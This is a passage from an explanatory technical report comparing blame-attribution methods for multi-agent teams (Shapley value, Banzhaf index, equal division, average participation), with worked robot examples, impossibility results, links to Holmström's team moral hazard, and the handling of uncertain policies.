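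The four agents have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The constraint holds if the weights of those choosing action 1 add up to at least a threshold, which the researchers set to 1, 7, 9 or 10 in different versions. These thresholds require at least one, two, three and four agents respectively, though at 7 and 9 not every group of that size has enough weight. All four agents always choose action 0, so the constraint always fails. A coalition with enough weight could satisfy it at every rewarded step, and one without it never could, so each coalition's shortfall is either all of Δ or 0.

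The scores below are multiples of Δ, worked out from the definitions.

| Threshold | Coalitions that could repair the loss | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any agent or group | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 and 4; any three that include 4; all four | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 2, 3 and 4; all four | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
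| 10 | all four | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

At threshold 7, for example, agent 4 makes a difference when it joins agent 3 alone, any two of the other agents, or all three. These are five of the eight sets the others can form, a fraction of 0.625. With four rewarded steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is about 7.88 and the total blame is about 9.85.

Triantafyllou and colleagues plot the total blame for each version and report that the Banzhaf index violated validity when at least two agents were needed. This agrees with the calculation, where only threshold 7 gives a total above 1. At threshold 9, agent 1's weight is too small for it to replace any other agent, so the other three are all necessary and the total is 3/4, as expected for a fixed group of three. If the four agents had equal weights and any three were enough, the total would be 1.5.

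### A weaker hold on the actual team

Giving up efficiency does not improve the agents' incentives. The two methods assign the same blame when there are only two agents, so the two-agent game in which agent 1 is blamed more for helping is a counterexample for both. In larger teams, the Banzhaf index can make the problem worse, because a blame-minimising agent maximises an average of returns that gives even less weight to the actual team.

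In the earlier ten-robot example, robot 1 chooses between boxes that earn 6 and a pallet worth 7. It can't move the pallet without help from one of the other nine robots, which are parked.

| Robot 1's policy | Return | Shortfall | Shapley blame of robot 1 | Banzhaf blame of robot 1 | Total Banzhaf blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry boxes | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.998 | 1.016 |
| Wait by the pallet | 0 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.152 |

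Robot 1 can lose almost all of its blame by giving up useful work. Under the Shapley value, waiting lowers its blame only if the pallet is worth more than 6.67. Under the Banzhaf index, the threshold is only 6.02, because the outcome that actually occurs counts for just 1/512 of the average.

The last column shows that the total blame falls by 85% even though the loss grows sevenfold, which cannot happen with the Shapley value. Once robot 1 is waiting, any parked robot could move the pallet with it. Each parked robot therefore makes a difference only if no other parked robot has already joined, and a random coalition rarely leaves out all the others. An evaluator who used the total blame to track the team's performance would conclude that it had improved.

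### When does over-blaming matter?

The excess blame matters most when somebody has to pay. Suppose 101 companies each run one agent, and a majority of the agents had to act differently to prevent some damage. If each company owes the client the damage multiplied by its agent's Banzhaf score, the client collects eight times the damage. The companies could fairly object that most of this money compensates for a loss that never happened. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* notes that efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total, is useful when there is a total to allocate, as in cost-sharing.

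In a discussion of uncertain policies, Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that under-blaming agents can encourage bad behaviour because it shrinks the penalties. The Banzhaf index can have this effect even when the evaluator knows every policy. If any one of ten agents could have repaired a loss, the index assigns each agent 1/512 of it in blame. An agent that had to give up the equivalent of 1% of the loss to make the repair would do better to accept the blame, even though the repair would save the team the whole loss. Under the Shapley value, each agent's blame would be 10% of the loss, so the agent would do better to make the repair.

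A developer who only wants to know which agent to retrain first doesn't need the scores to add up to the loss. At threshold 7 in the graph experiment, the Shapley scores are 1/12 for agents 1 and 2, 1/4 for agent 3 and 7/12 for agent 4, the same order as under the Banzhaf index. The two methods never rank two agents in opposite orders if one would add at least as much as the other to every coalition that contains neither of them. This condition always holds for a heavier agent compared with a lighter one.

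Without that relation, the order can differ. In an example with four agents and a loss of 5, agent 1 could repair 3 by itself. Agent 2 could repair nothing by itself, but all 5 with the help of either agent 3 or agent 4. Agent 1 could also repair all 5, but only if both agents 3 and 4 helped. Every other coalition could repair only as much as the best group within it.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
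|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.92 | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Banzhaf index | 2.125 | 2.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 6.75 |

The Shapley value puts agent 1 first because it gives a weight of 1/4 to what an agent could repair alone. The Banzhaf index gives that only 1/8, so agent 2's usefulness in pairs counts for more. Both orders are valid, but they rest on different assumptions about which other agents would change along with the one being scored. A developer who knows how many agents it can retrain at once has a better basis for choosing the weights than either formula provides.

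Comparing scores from different incidents is riskier. Suppose an agent takes part in two incidents with equal losses, each with a team of eleven. Any one agent could have prevented the first loss, while preventing the second would have taken six. The agent's Banzhaf blame is 1/1024 of the loss in the first incident and 252/1024 in the second, while its Shapley blame is 1/11 in both. If an evaluator adds up Banzhaf scores over a year, the incidents that needed about half the team can dominate the record even when other losses were much larger.

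### Can rescaling repair the totals?

The obvious repair is to multiply every score by the same factor so that they add up to the shortfall:

rescaled β_i = Δ · β_i / Σ β_j

Writers on voting have long rescaled the index. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) distinguishes the absolute Penrose–Banzhaf index from the relative one, which divides each score by the sum of all the scores. *TSO-DSOs Stable Cost Allocation for the Joint Procurement of Flexibility* (2021) uses the rescaled index to divide costs among electricity network operators. Whenever there is a loss, at least one agent must have a positive score, so rescaling is possible. It also keeps the order of the agents within each incident.

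The rescaled index also keeps symmetry and adds efficiency. By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only method that has both of these properties and contribution monotonicity. The rescaled index lacks contribution monotonicity because it differs from the Shapley value: at threshold 7, it gives agent 4 half of the loss instead of 7/12.

Suppose the three idle robots also have a second crate, worth 2 instead of 1, that only robots 2 and 3 together can lift, and that the team has time for just one crate. Robot 1's marginal contributions do not change.

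| Blame of robot 1 | One crate | Two crates |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled Banzhaf index | 0.33 | 0.4 |

With the second crate, the shortfall is 2 and the unscaled scores add up to 2.5, so the factor rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Robot 1's blame rises because of an opportunity that only its colleagues missed. Even if the first crate were worth 0.9 in the second situation, which would lower both of robot 1's non-zero contributions, its rescaled blame would be about 0.37, still more than before.

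Rescaling has another drawback. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) notes that rescaling a related family of indices restores efficiency but loses additivity. An evaluator who scores two independent tasks separately and adds the results may then assign different blame from one who scores them as a single problem.

Rescaling the scores to add up to the shortfall doesn't fix the incentives. With two agents, the scores already add up to the shortfall, so rescaling changes nothing and agent 1 still gets more blame for helping. Among the ten robots, robot 1 would still lower its blame from 0.98 to 0.54 by abandoning the boxes.

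A more modest repair is to divide every score by the largest total that a team of that size can produce per unit of loss, which is 1.5 for four agents and about 8.04 for 101. The index then gains validity, because the total blame can't exceed the loss. It also keeps contribution monotonicity for a team of fixed size, because the divisor depends only on the number of agents. The scores still don't add up to the loss, and they can become very small. If at least 34 of 101 agents had to change to avoid the loss, the whole team's blame would total about 0.3% of the loss.

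## Can any method share out all the blame and still reward better work?

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no blame attribution method has efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. A cleverer formula therefore can't keep the fairness of the Shapley value and remove its bad incentive. Their proof uses the two-agent game in which agent 1 gets more Shapley blame after helping the team, but the argument covers every method with the four properties:

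1. Both agents play 0, so the return is 0 and the shortfall is 2. Either agent could repair all of it alone. Symmetry requires equal blame and efficiency requires a total of 2, so each agent receives 1.
2. Agent 1 switches to action 1. The return rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer add anything to any coalition, so by invariance its blame is 0.
3. By efficiency, agent 1 now receives the whole 1.1.
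4. The return rose while agent 2's policy stayed the same, so performance monotonicity does not allow agent 1's blame to exceed its earlier value of 1. This contradicts step 3.

The same holds for larger teams. If we add agents whose actions have no effect, they receive no blame under invariance, and the four steps still hold. The only exception is a team of one, because its single agent can receive the whole shortfall.

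### Favouring some agents does not help

A method cannot avoid the theorem by giving up symmetry alone, so it must give up at least one of the other three properties. The argument for this is derived in this report and does not come from the paper.

The rewards in the game are the same for both agents, so either could be the one to switch. Both agents again start by playing 0. If agent 1 switches to action 1, efficiency and invariance give it a blame of 1.1, and performance monotonicity then requires that its blame was at least 1.1 before the switch. The same reasoning applies if agent 2 switches instead, so its blame when both played 0 was also at least 1.1. Their combined blame was therefore at least 2.2, which violates efficiency because the shortfall was only 2.

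This argument doesn't assume equal treatment, so a method that puts more blame on senior agents, for example, also fails. No method can satisfy efficiency, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The Shapley value keeps efficiency and invariance. A method that keeps performance monotonicity must either blame agents who could have changed nothing or let the total blame differ from the loss.

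### Equal division blames the blameless

The simplest method with good incentives gives every agent the same share of the shortfall:

β_i = Δ / n

The scores add up to the shortfall, and the method treats all agents the same. An agent that raises the return by d lowers its own blame by d/n, so it has no reason to prefer a policy with a lower return. In the boxes and pallet example, robot 1's blame is 4 if it carries boxes and 7 if it waits for a parked colleague. Under the Shapley value, waiting would instead lower its blame from 4 to 3.

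Equal division lacks invariance, since eight of ten robots would together get 80% of the blame even if those eight could never do anything useful. Every agent gets the same score, so the scores can't help a developer choose which one to retrain. By Young's theorem, equal division also lacks contribution monotonicity, because it has efficiency and symmetry but differs from the Shapley value.

Another method exempts the bystanders and divides the shortfall equally among the pivotal agents, meaning those whose change of policy would add to the shortfall of at least one coalition. This restores invariance, so by the theorem it must violate performance monotonicity. In the two-agent game, both agents are pivotal at first and receive blame of 1 each. After agent 1 improves the outcome by switching to action 1, it is the only pivotal agent, so it bears all the remaining blame and its share rises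 to 1.1, as under the Shapley value.

### Holmström's theorem on pay in teams

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) describes a similar conflict in economics. In his model, each worker on a team chooses how much effort to make and alone bears the burden of it. Nobody can observe individual efforts, so pay can depend only on the team's total output. A rule for sharing that output is budget-balanced if the workers' pay always adds up to exactly what the team produces. Holmström proves that no budget-balanced rule makes the efficient effort levels a Nash equilibrium.

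Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) fills in the gaps in Holmström's proof. Suppose everyone makes the efficient effort except one worker, who slackens just enough to reduce output by a small amount ε. At the efficient point, the last bit of effort costs a worker as much as it produces, so slackening saves that worker about ε. To deter this, the rule must cut the worker's pay by at least that much. But nobody knows who slackened, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by about ε. With n workers, total pay must fall by about nε, but budget balance allows it to fall only by ε.

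Suppose two workers each produce one unit of output per unit of effort, and an effort of a costs a²/2. If each makes an effort of 1, they produce 2 at a total cost of 1, for a net value of 1, which is the best possible. If they split the output equally, each keeps half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each stops at an effort of 0.5 and the net value falls to 0.75.

More elaborate formulas don't solve the problem. Iwata's *Team production and constant share* shows that if some budget-balanced rule can sustain a given level of performance, a rule that pays each worker a fixed percentage of output can sustain it too.

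The theorem no longer applies if the team can throw money away. In one scheme that Border describes, each worker receives a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example, the sum could be 0.6 each. Working costs each worker 0.5, so neither gains by doing less while the other works. Neither of them receives the remaining 0.8 of output. The scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which neither worker does anything, because reaching the target alone would cost a worker 2, more than the 0.6 payment.

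### Where the comparison with blame holds

Both theorems show a conflict between making the numbers add up exactly and giving each agent a reason to do better. In both settings, giving up exact totals allows better incentives. But neither theorem implies the other, and the failures they describe are different.

Equal shares of pay fail for Holmström's workers because they dislike effort. In the main case here, an agent cares only about its blame and gives up nothing by improving, so even a small reduction in blame is enough to make it improve, and equal division works. Equal shares would also give Holmström's workers the right incentives if they didn't mind effort.

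In Holmström's model, efficient effort is never an equilibrium under a budget-balanced rule, but the best joint policy is an equilibrium under every blame method that has validity, because every agent's score is then zero and can't go lower. The theorem on blame concerns agents who have not reached the best joint policy, including those who can't because their teammates won't change.

The evaluator of blame also has much more information than Holmström's sharing rule, which depends only on output. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a rule can distribute all the output and still bring about efficient effort if it also uses some information on individual efforts, such as a ranking of the partners. The conflict over blame persists even when the evaluator knows every policy exactly, because invariance, a fairness requirement that Holmström did not impose, rules out a solution.

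The comparison becomes much closer if agents do bear costs that the team's return leaves out, such as the computing time that each agent's owner pays for. Suppose an agent in a team of ten could raise the return by 1 at a private cost equivalent to 0.2 units of blame. Equal division would lower its blame by only 0.1, so it would not make the improvement.

The Shapley value can also work better than equal division when effort is burdensome. Chen, Huang and Huang (2023), in *Information Elicitation from Decentralized Crowd Without Verification*, study two people who must answer a yes-or-no question together, such as whether a painting is genuine. Each can make an effort, which raises their own chance of answering correctly from 0.5 to some higher value. They can pay into a common pool and divide it equally, according to whether their answers agree, or by the Shapley value. If the two people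 differ enough in how much they value a correct answer, the Shapley division leads to accuracy and total welfare at least as high as under the other two divisions.

Under equal division, a member gets half the pool with or without effort, while under the Shapley value, effort always earns a larger share. The situation in which Shapley incentives go wrong also doesn't arise in this model, because each member's effort adds (2a − 1)/4 to the team's accuracy whether or not the other makes an effort. Neither can therefore gain by acting as if the other were an ideal partner.

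### Designing rewards for separate controllers

Engineers face a related limit when they build a system from separate controllers and give each its own objective, called a utility. They want the best overall behaviour to be a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. Marden and Wierman prove in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* that budget-balanced utilities cannot guarantee this.

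Giving every controller an equal share of the whole system's value would balance the budget and make the best overall behaviour an equilibrium. This isn't a counterexample, because in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman consider local utilities, each of which depends only on the part of the system the controller itself uses. An equal share of everything isn't local. As with blame, equal division aligns the agents only by making each of them answer for matters in which it has no part. The two researchers instead let each controller's utility depend on an additional piece of information, a state, so that the agents play a more general kind of game.

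These results are about exact optimality. Shapley-type sharing rules do better when a fraction of the optimum is enough. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) studies people who divide limited time among several projects, as contributors to question-and-answer websites do. The participants in each project share its value. If every participant receives at least the value that would be lost without their contribution, every Nash equilibrium produces at least half the best possible total value.

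The proof compares the equilibrium with the best plan. In equilibrium, no one gains by switching alone to their part of the best plan, so the equilibrium value is at least the sum of what each person would earn by switching. Each person would earn at least what their switch adds to the total value, and these additions sum to at least the best value minus the equilibrium value. The equilibrium value is therefore at least half the best value.

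Shapley sharing meets the condition under Bachrach and colleagues' assumption of diminishing returns, which means that a contribution adds less when others have contributed more. A participant therefore adds the least when they join last, so their Shapley share, which averages what they add over all joining orders, can't be lower than that. The bound of one half is tight for a related rule that shares value in proportion to the quality of the contributions. In the worst case, everyone joins one easy project that hardly needs them, and nobody works on the harder ones. If all projects respond to effort in the same proportional way, that rule achieves at least 94% of the best value in pure equilibria, where nobody chooses at random.

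These guarantees weaken when effort is costly. If each person's cost grows with the square of their total effort, equilibria still yield at least a third of the best value net of costs. If cost is proportional to effort, that fraction can shrink as the group grows. In an example from Bachrach and colleagues, ten people on a single project, shared in proportion to quality, achieve only 19% of the best net value.

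The guarantee does not extend to the robots and their crate. The proof requires diminishing returns, but here returns increase, since one lifter alone adds nothing and a second adds everything. The sharing rules also divide the value actually produced and compare each contribution with contributing nothing. They do not depend on what ideal teammates could have achieved, which is what distorts Shapley blame.

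### Blaming each agent for what it could have repaired alone

Besides the Banzhaf index, Triantafyllou and colleagues examine three methods that give up efficiency. The simplest is the one from the gridworld test that blames each agent for the loss it could have repaired alone. They call it marginal contribution:

β_i = Δ_i = (max over ρ_i of J(ρ_i, π_{−i})) − J(π)

If an agent raises the return by d, its blame falls by exactly d, which is n times the reduction under equal division. The agent with a private cost of 0.2 would now make the improvement, because its blame would fall by 1.

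Multi-agent learning uses the same idea, called difference rewards. An agent's difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if the agent had taken a fixed default action. The agent cannot influence the subtracted part, so it can increase its reward only by improving the team's result. Marginal contribution reverses the sign and replaces the default action with the agent's best response, but neither change alters the incentive.

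The scores can add up to far more than the shortfall. The two cars on the snowy road would receive 0.8 and 0.4, a total of 1.2, although the shortfall was 0.88. If each of n agents could have made up the whole shortfall alone, the scores add up to n times the shortfall.

Dividing every score by n removes this problem. No Δ_i exceeds Δ, so the total can't exceed Δ either, and for a team of fixed size the scaled method keeps all the good properties of the original. But if no agent could have improved anything alone, every score is zero, and scaling can't change that. Marginal contribution therefore assigns no blame to any of the three idle robots, even though they lost the whole reward.

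### Blame within what each group could have repaired

Max-efficient rationality chooses the scores that solve this problem:

maximise Σ β_i, subject to Σ_{i in S} β_i ≤ Δ_S for every set S of agents

The constraints express a property called rationality, which means that no group receives more total blame than the shortfall it could have repaired. The objective and the constraints are linear in the scores, so standard linear programming software can solve the problem once all the coalition shortfalls are known. The method is related to the core from cooperative game theory, which here would be the set of all ways to divide the whole shortfall without breaking these limits. Sometimes no such division exists, so the method only maximizes the total blame within the limits.

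For the two cars, the largest total blame is 0.88, the full shortfall. But the first car can receive anything from 0.48 to 0.8, with the rest going to the second. The method therefore needs a rule for choosing among these solutions, and it is symmetric only if that rule makes it so.

The choice of solution also affects incentives. In the gridworld test, Triantafyllou and colleagues always picked the solution that blamed the supervising agent, A2, the most. With two agents, this solution blames A2 for exactly the loss it could have repaired alone, so the method was bound to match marginal contribution and pass the test.

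In the two-agent game, no tie-breaking rule gives both agents good incentives. Max-efficient rationality assigns the whole shortfall both when the agents play 0 and after either switches to action 1, so the argument that ruled out favouring some agents applies here too. If ties are split equally, agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 1.1, as before.

Rationality also rules out blame for most failures of coordination, because an agent that could not have repaired anything alone must get zero blame. The idle robots' total blame must therefore be zero, even though any two of them could have repaired everything together.

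### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues designed their own method, average participation, to assign some blame for failures of coordination while mostly keeping the incentive to perform well. An agent that is not pivotal receives no blame. A pivotal agent i receives

β_i = 1 / (2^n − 1) · Σ Δ_T / p(T)

where the sum runs over all coalitions T that contain agent i, and p(T) is the number of pivotal agents in T. For each of the 2^n − 1 non-empty coalitions, the method divides the coalition shortfall equally among the coalition's pivotal members. It then averages the results over all the coalitions.

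In the example with three idle robots, each of the three pairs has a shortfall of 1, and so does the full team. Robot 1 gets 1/2 from each of the two pairs it belongs to and 1/3 from the full team. Its blame is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 7 = 4/21, or about 0.19. Together, the three robots receive 4/7 of the loss.

Average participation uses only the shortfalls of coalitions that include the agent, whereas the Shapley value also subtracts what each coalition could have repaired without the agent. If the agent raises the return by d, the shortfalls that average participation uses all fall by exactly d, so the agent's blame must fall too, provided that the same agents remain pivotal. The researchers call this weaker form of performance monotonicity c-performance monotonicity, after the function c that records who is pivotal.

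The pallet example illustrates the difference.

| Blame of robot 1 | Carry boxes | Wait by the pallet |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 3 |
| Equal division | 4 | 7 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 6 |
| Average participation | 1.33 | 4.33 |

Only the Shapley value rewards robot 1 for giving up the boxes. Both robots are pivotal in either case, so average participation has to give the right incentive.

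Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that average participation is the only method with symmetry, invariance and three further properties. The first, average efficiency, requires the total blame to equal the average shortfall of all non-empty coalitions. The other two compare situations in which the same agents are pivotal. Under c-participation monotonicity, an agent's blame can't be lower in one situation than in another if every coalition that includes it could repair at least as much in the first. Under relative c-participation monotonicity, if one pivotal agent's coalitions gained more to repair than another's, its blame must increase more.

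This theorem gives a weaker reason to use its method than Young's does. An evaluator might want Young's conditions before seeing any formula, but average efficiency is harder to justify. Validity is a reason to keep the total at or below the shortfall, but not to make it an average over coalitions that mostly have no chance of forming.

### The methods compared

Most of the table comes from the results of Triantafyllou and colleagues, but the rows for equal division and for marginal contribution divided by n follow from the definitions.

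| Method | Validity | Efficiency | Rationality | Symmetry | Invariance | Contribution monotonicity | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf index | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Equal division | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Marginal contribution | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Marginal contribution divided by n | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes, for fixed n | yes |
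| Max-efficient rationality | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Average participation | yes | weaker form | no | yes | yes | no | weaker form |

The number of these properties a method has is a poor guide to how informative it is. Marginal contribution divided by n has the most, lacking only efficiency, but a useless method that gives every agent a score of zero has the same six. The graph experiment, in which higher thresholds require more agents to change, is a better guide. The table gives the total blame as a multiple of the shortfall, calculated from the definitions.

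| Threshold | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2/15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/15 |

The totals for average participation count the coalitions that could repair the loss. Five of the 15 non-empty coalitions could do so at threshold 7, but only the full team could at threshold 10. These totals agree with what Triantafyllou and colleagues report, which is that average participation stays valid but assigns much less blame as the need for coordination grows.

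Average participation assigns hardly any blame in larger teams. If ten agents must all change to repair the loss, it assigns a total of 1/1023 of the loss, or about 0.01% to each agent. An agent that would be even slightly worse off for changing would ignore such a small penalty. A developer could multiply the scores by a constant, but a constant large enough for this case would assign far too much blame wherever one agent could have repaired the loss alone.

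Average participation also distinguishes less sharply between agents than the Shapley value does. At threshold 7, the Shapley value assigns agents 4 and 1 blame of 7/12 and 1/12, a ratio of seven. Average participation assigns them about 0.117 and 0.061, a ratio of less than two. Agent 1 receives a share in every successful coalition it belongs to, even if the coalition would have succeeded without it.

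### When average participation punishes improvement

The guarantee for average participation holds only while the same agents remain pivotal, and an agent can change who is pivotal by changing its own policy. The two-agent game shows what can happen if the reward of 0.9 becomes 0.3.

| Agent 1's action | Return | Δ_S for agent 1 alone | Δ_S for agent 2 alone | Δ_S for both | Pivotal agents | Blame of agent 1 |
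|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | both | (2 + 2/2) / 3 = 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | agent 1 | (1.7 + 1.7) / 3 ≈ 1.13 |

Agent 1's blame rises from 1 to about 1.13 even though it improves the return. If agent 2 had remained pivotal, the two would have split the joint shortfall of 1.7, and agent 1's blame would have fallen to 0.85. But agent 2 can no longer contribute to any repair, so agent 1 takes over agent 2's half of the joint shortfall.

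With the original reward of 0.9, agent 1's blame under average participation falls from 1 to 0.73. In this game, improvement raises agent 1's blame only if the new reward is below 0.5, whereas the threshold under the Shapley value is 1. Average participation therefore narrows the range in which the bad incentive appears but doesn't remove the incentive.

### Is performance monotonicity the right demand?

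Performance monotonicity requires equal blame for policies with equal returns. At threshold 10 in the graph experiment, the team gains nothing until all four agents switch to action 1. If only agent 1 switches, the return stays the same, so agent 1's blame can't fall, even though it has done everything a solution requires of it.

Agent 1's Shapley blame falls from a quarter of the shortfall to zero, because the other three agents could now repair the loss even if it changed nothing. Under equal division, its blame stays at a quarter.

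Invariance makes the consequence more severe. Any method that satisfies both invariance and performance monotonicity must assign no blame when every agent has to change, however large the loss. After agent 1 has switched, it can add nothing to any coalition, so invariance gives it zero blame. Performance monotonicity requires its blame to be the same before and after the switch, so it must have been zero from the start. The same reasoning applies to each of the other agents. Average participation avoids this result only by violating performance monotonicity. Its blame for agent 1 falls from 1/60 of the shortfall to zero while the return stays the same.

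Because of these zeros, a blame-averse agent would have no reason to switch first. The table shows the Shapley blame of each agent that has not yet switched, as four agents switch one after another.

| Agents that have switched | Return | Shapley blame of each remaining agent |
|---|---|---|
| none | unchanged | 1/4 of Δ |
| one | unchanged | 1/3 of Δ |
| two | unchanged | 1/2 of Δ |
| three | unchanged | all of Δ |
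| four | best possible | none remaining |

At every stage, an agent that has not yet switched can bring its Shapley blame to zero by switching, so agents who minimise their Shapley blame would solve the problem together. Under marginal contribution, no agent has a reason to switch until three others have done so. Under equal division, an agent's blame stays at a quarter of the shortfall until the last switch.

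The impossibility theorem would still hold if performance monotonicity were weakened to apply only when the return strictly rises, because the proof uses a strict rise from 0 to 0.9. Under this weaker condition, though, the Shapley value could reward agent 1 for its switch.

Under the weaker property, a method with invariance and validity must also leave much of some losses unassigned. In a ten-agent version of the two-agent game, the reward is a tiny amount r whenever anyone plays 1. If nobody does, the reward is 2 when at least one agent plays 2. When all ten play 0, their blame totals at most 2, so at least one of them receives no more than 0.2. If that agent switches to action 1, the return rises slightly, so its blame must not rise. It is now the only pivotal agent, so nobody else can receive any blame, and about 90% of the loss remains unassigned.

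The weaker property also doesn't protect an agent whose first step slightly lowers the team's return. Suppose four robots must all lift a crate to earn 1, and each robot that lifts reduces the team's return by 0.01. While all are idle, each has a Shapley blame of 0.24. If robot 1 starts lifting alone, the return falls by 0.01, and robot 1's Shapley blame drops to 0.0075. Even the weaker property rules out this drop, because robot 1 would receive more blame for going back to idling, which gives a higher return.

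Whether robot 1 deserves the lower score depends on what the others will do. It is wasting energy if they never lift, but it has taken a necessary first step if they are about to learn. Performance monotonicity evaluates each agent with its teammates' policies held fixed, which suits a team whose other members will not change.

In the pallet example, the Shapley value rewards robot 1 for abandoning useful work if robot 2 stays parked whatever happens. But if robot 2 also tries to minimise its Shapley blame, it has a reason to go to the pallet while robot 1 is still carrying boxes. That move leaves the team's return at 6, but it cuts robot 2's blame from 4 to 0 and raises robot 1's from 4 to 8. Robot 1 can then remove its own blame by joining robot 2, which raises the team's return to 14. Under equal division or marginal contribution, neither robot could lower its blame by going to the pallet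 first, so the team's return could stay at 6.

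## What happens when the agents' behaviour is only partly known?

So far, the evaluator has known exactly how each agent behaves in every state. In practice, an evaluator often has only logs of what the agents did, for example because the agents belong to different companies or some of them are people. A log records an agent's actions only in the states the team visited. Coalition shortfalls also depend on states the team would have reached if some members had behaved better, and the logs may hardly cover these.

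Triantafyllou and colleagues represent what the evaluator knows as an uncertainty set. For each state, the set contains all the action probabilities consistent with the evidence. They assume the true policy is always in the set and suggest deriving the set from confidence intervals.

In the pallet example, the evaluator knows that robot 2 is parked. Robot 1 carries boxes with some unknown probability q and otherwise waits by the pallet. If it carried boxes in 15 of 25 logged rounds, the estimate of q is 0.6, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many rounds.

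A 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. On a board with 64 states, 64 independent intervals would all contain their true values only about 4% of the time. The evaluator must therefore either use wider intervals in each state or accept a high probability of being right instead of a guarantee. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow for the second option.

### Three ways to compute a Shapley score

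When robot 1 carries boxes with probability q, the Shapley value gives it a blame of 3 + q and gives robot 2 a blame of 11 − 7q. If the true q is 0.5, the correct scores are 3.5 and 7.5, which add up to the shortfall of 11.

The simplest approach is to apply the usual formula to a point estimate, the evaluator's single best guess of the policies. With q = 0.6, robot 1 receives 3.6 in blame, which is slightly too much. If the robot had carried boxes in 10 of the 25 rounds, the estimate would be 0.4 and the total blame would be 11.6, more than the team lost. A point estimate therefore does not guarantee validity or Blackstone consistency, which requires that no agent receive more blame when its policy is uncertain than it would if the policy were known.

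To guarantee validity, the evaluator can assume the most favourable joint policy in the set:

π̂ = the policy in the uncertainty set with the highest return J

The true policy is in the set, so J(π̂) is at least the true return. Shapley scores computed from π̂ add up to the best achievable return minus J(π̂), so their total can't exceed the true shortfall. In the example, the most favourable value of q is 0.8, which gives a total blame of 9.2.

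But robot 1 now receives 3.8 in blame, even more than under the point estimate. The evaluator has assumed that robot 1 helps the team more than it does, and under the Shapley value an agent that helps more can receive more blame. The lack of performance monotonicity is therefore a problem even when no agent is trying to lower its score.

Blackstone consistency is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To achieve it, the evaluator finds the lowest score that each agent could have under any plausible policy:

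β̂_i = min over π in the uncertainty set of β_i(π)

The policies considered include the true one, so an agent's minimum score can't exceed its true score. The total of these minimums therefore can't exceed the shortfall, so this method also has validity.

| Method | q assumed for robot 1's score | q assumed for robot 2's score | Blame of robot 1 | Blame of robot 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
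| Known policies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11 |
| Point estimate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| Most favourable policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Separate minimum | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 8.8 |

The separate minimum gives each robot the benefit of the doubt, scoring robot 1 as if it often waits and robot 2 as if robot 1 rarely does. No single policy fits both scores, so the total is lower than with the most favourable policy.

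### The link to robust planning

Finding the most favourable policy is an ordinary planning problem in which the agents have a limited range of behaviour. The separate minimum is harder to compute because the same uncertain policy affects both returns that are added to an agent's score and returns that are subtracted from it.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore optimise each return on its own. With B_S again standing for the return after the agents in S switch to their best joint response, the relaxed score is

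β̂_i = Σ w_S · ( min B_{S∪{i}} − max B_S )

where each minimum and maximum is taken over the plausible policies. The result is never higher than the exact minimum, so Blackstone consistency survives, but the agents receive less blame. Robot 1's score drops from 3.4 to 2.2, because the calculation assumes q = 0.8 for the team's actual return and q = 0.4 for what robot 2 could have achieved.

Each of these smaller problems resembles robust planning, in which a planner does not know exactly how its environment works and prepares for the worst case. For a coalition, the agents outside it are part of the environment. To find the minimum for a coalition C, the algorithm starts with a guess at the value V of each state and keeps updating it:

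V(s) ← min over the outsiders' plausible behaviour in s of [ max over C's actions of E( R + γ·V(s′) ) ]

Here s′ is the next state. A linear program finds the outsiders' behaviour that makes the coalition's best reply worth the least, and a search through the coalition's actions finds that reply. For the maximum, the algorithm uses the outsiders' most helpful behaviour instead. It can handle each state separately because each has its own uncertainty set, so the behaviour assumed in one state doesn't restrict what can be assumed in another.

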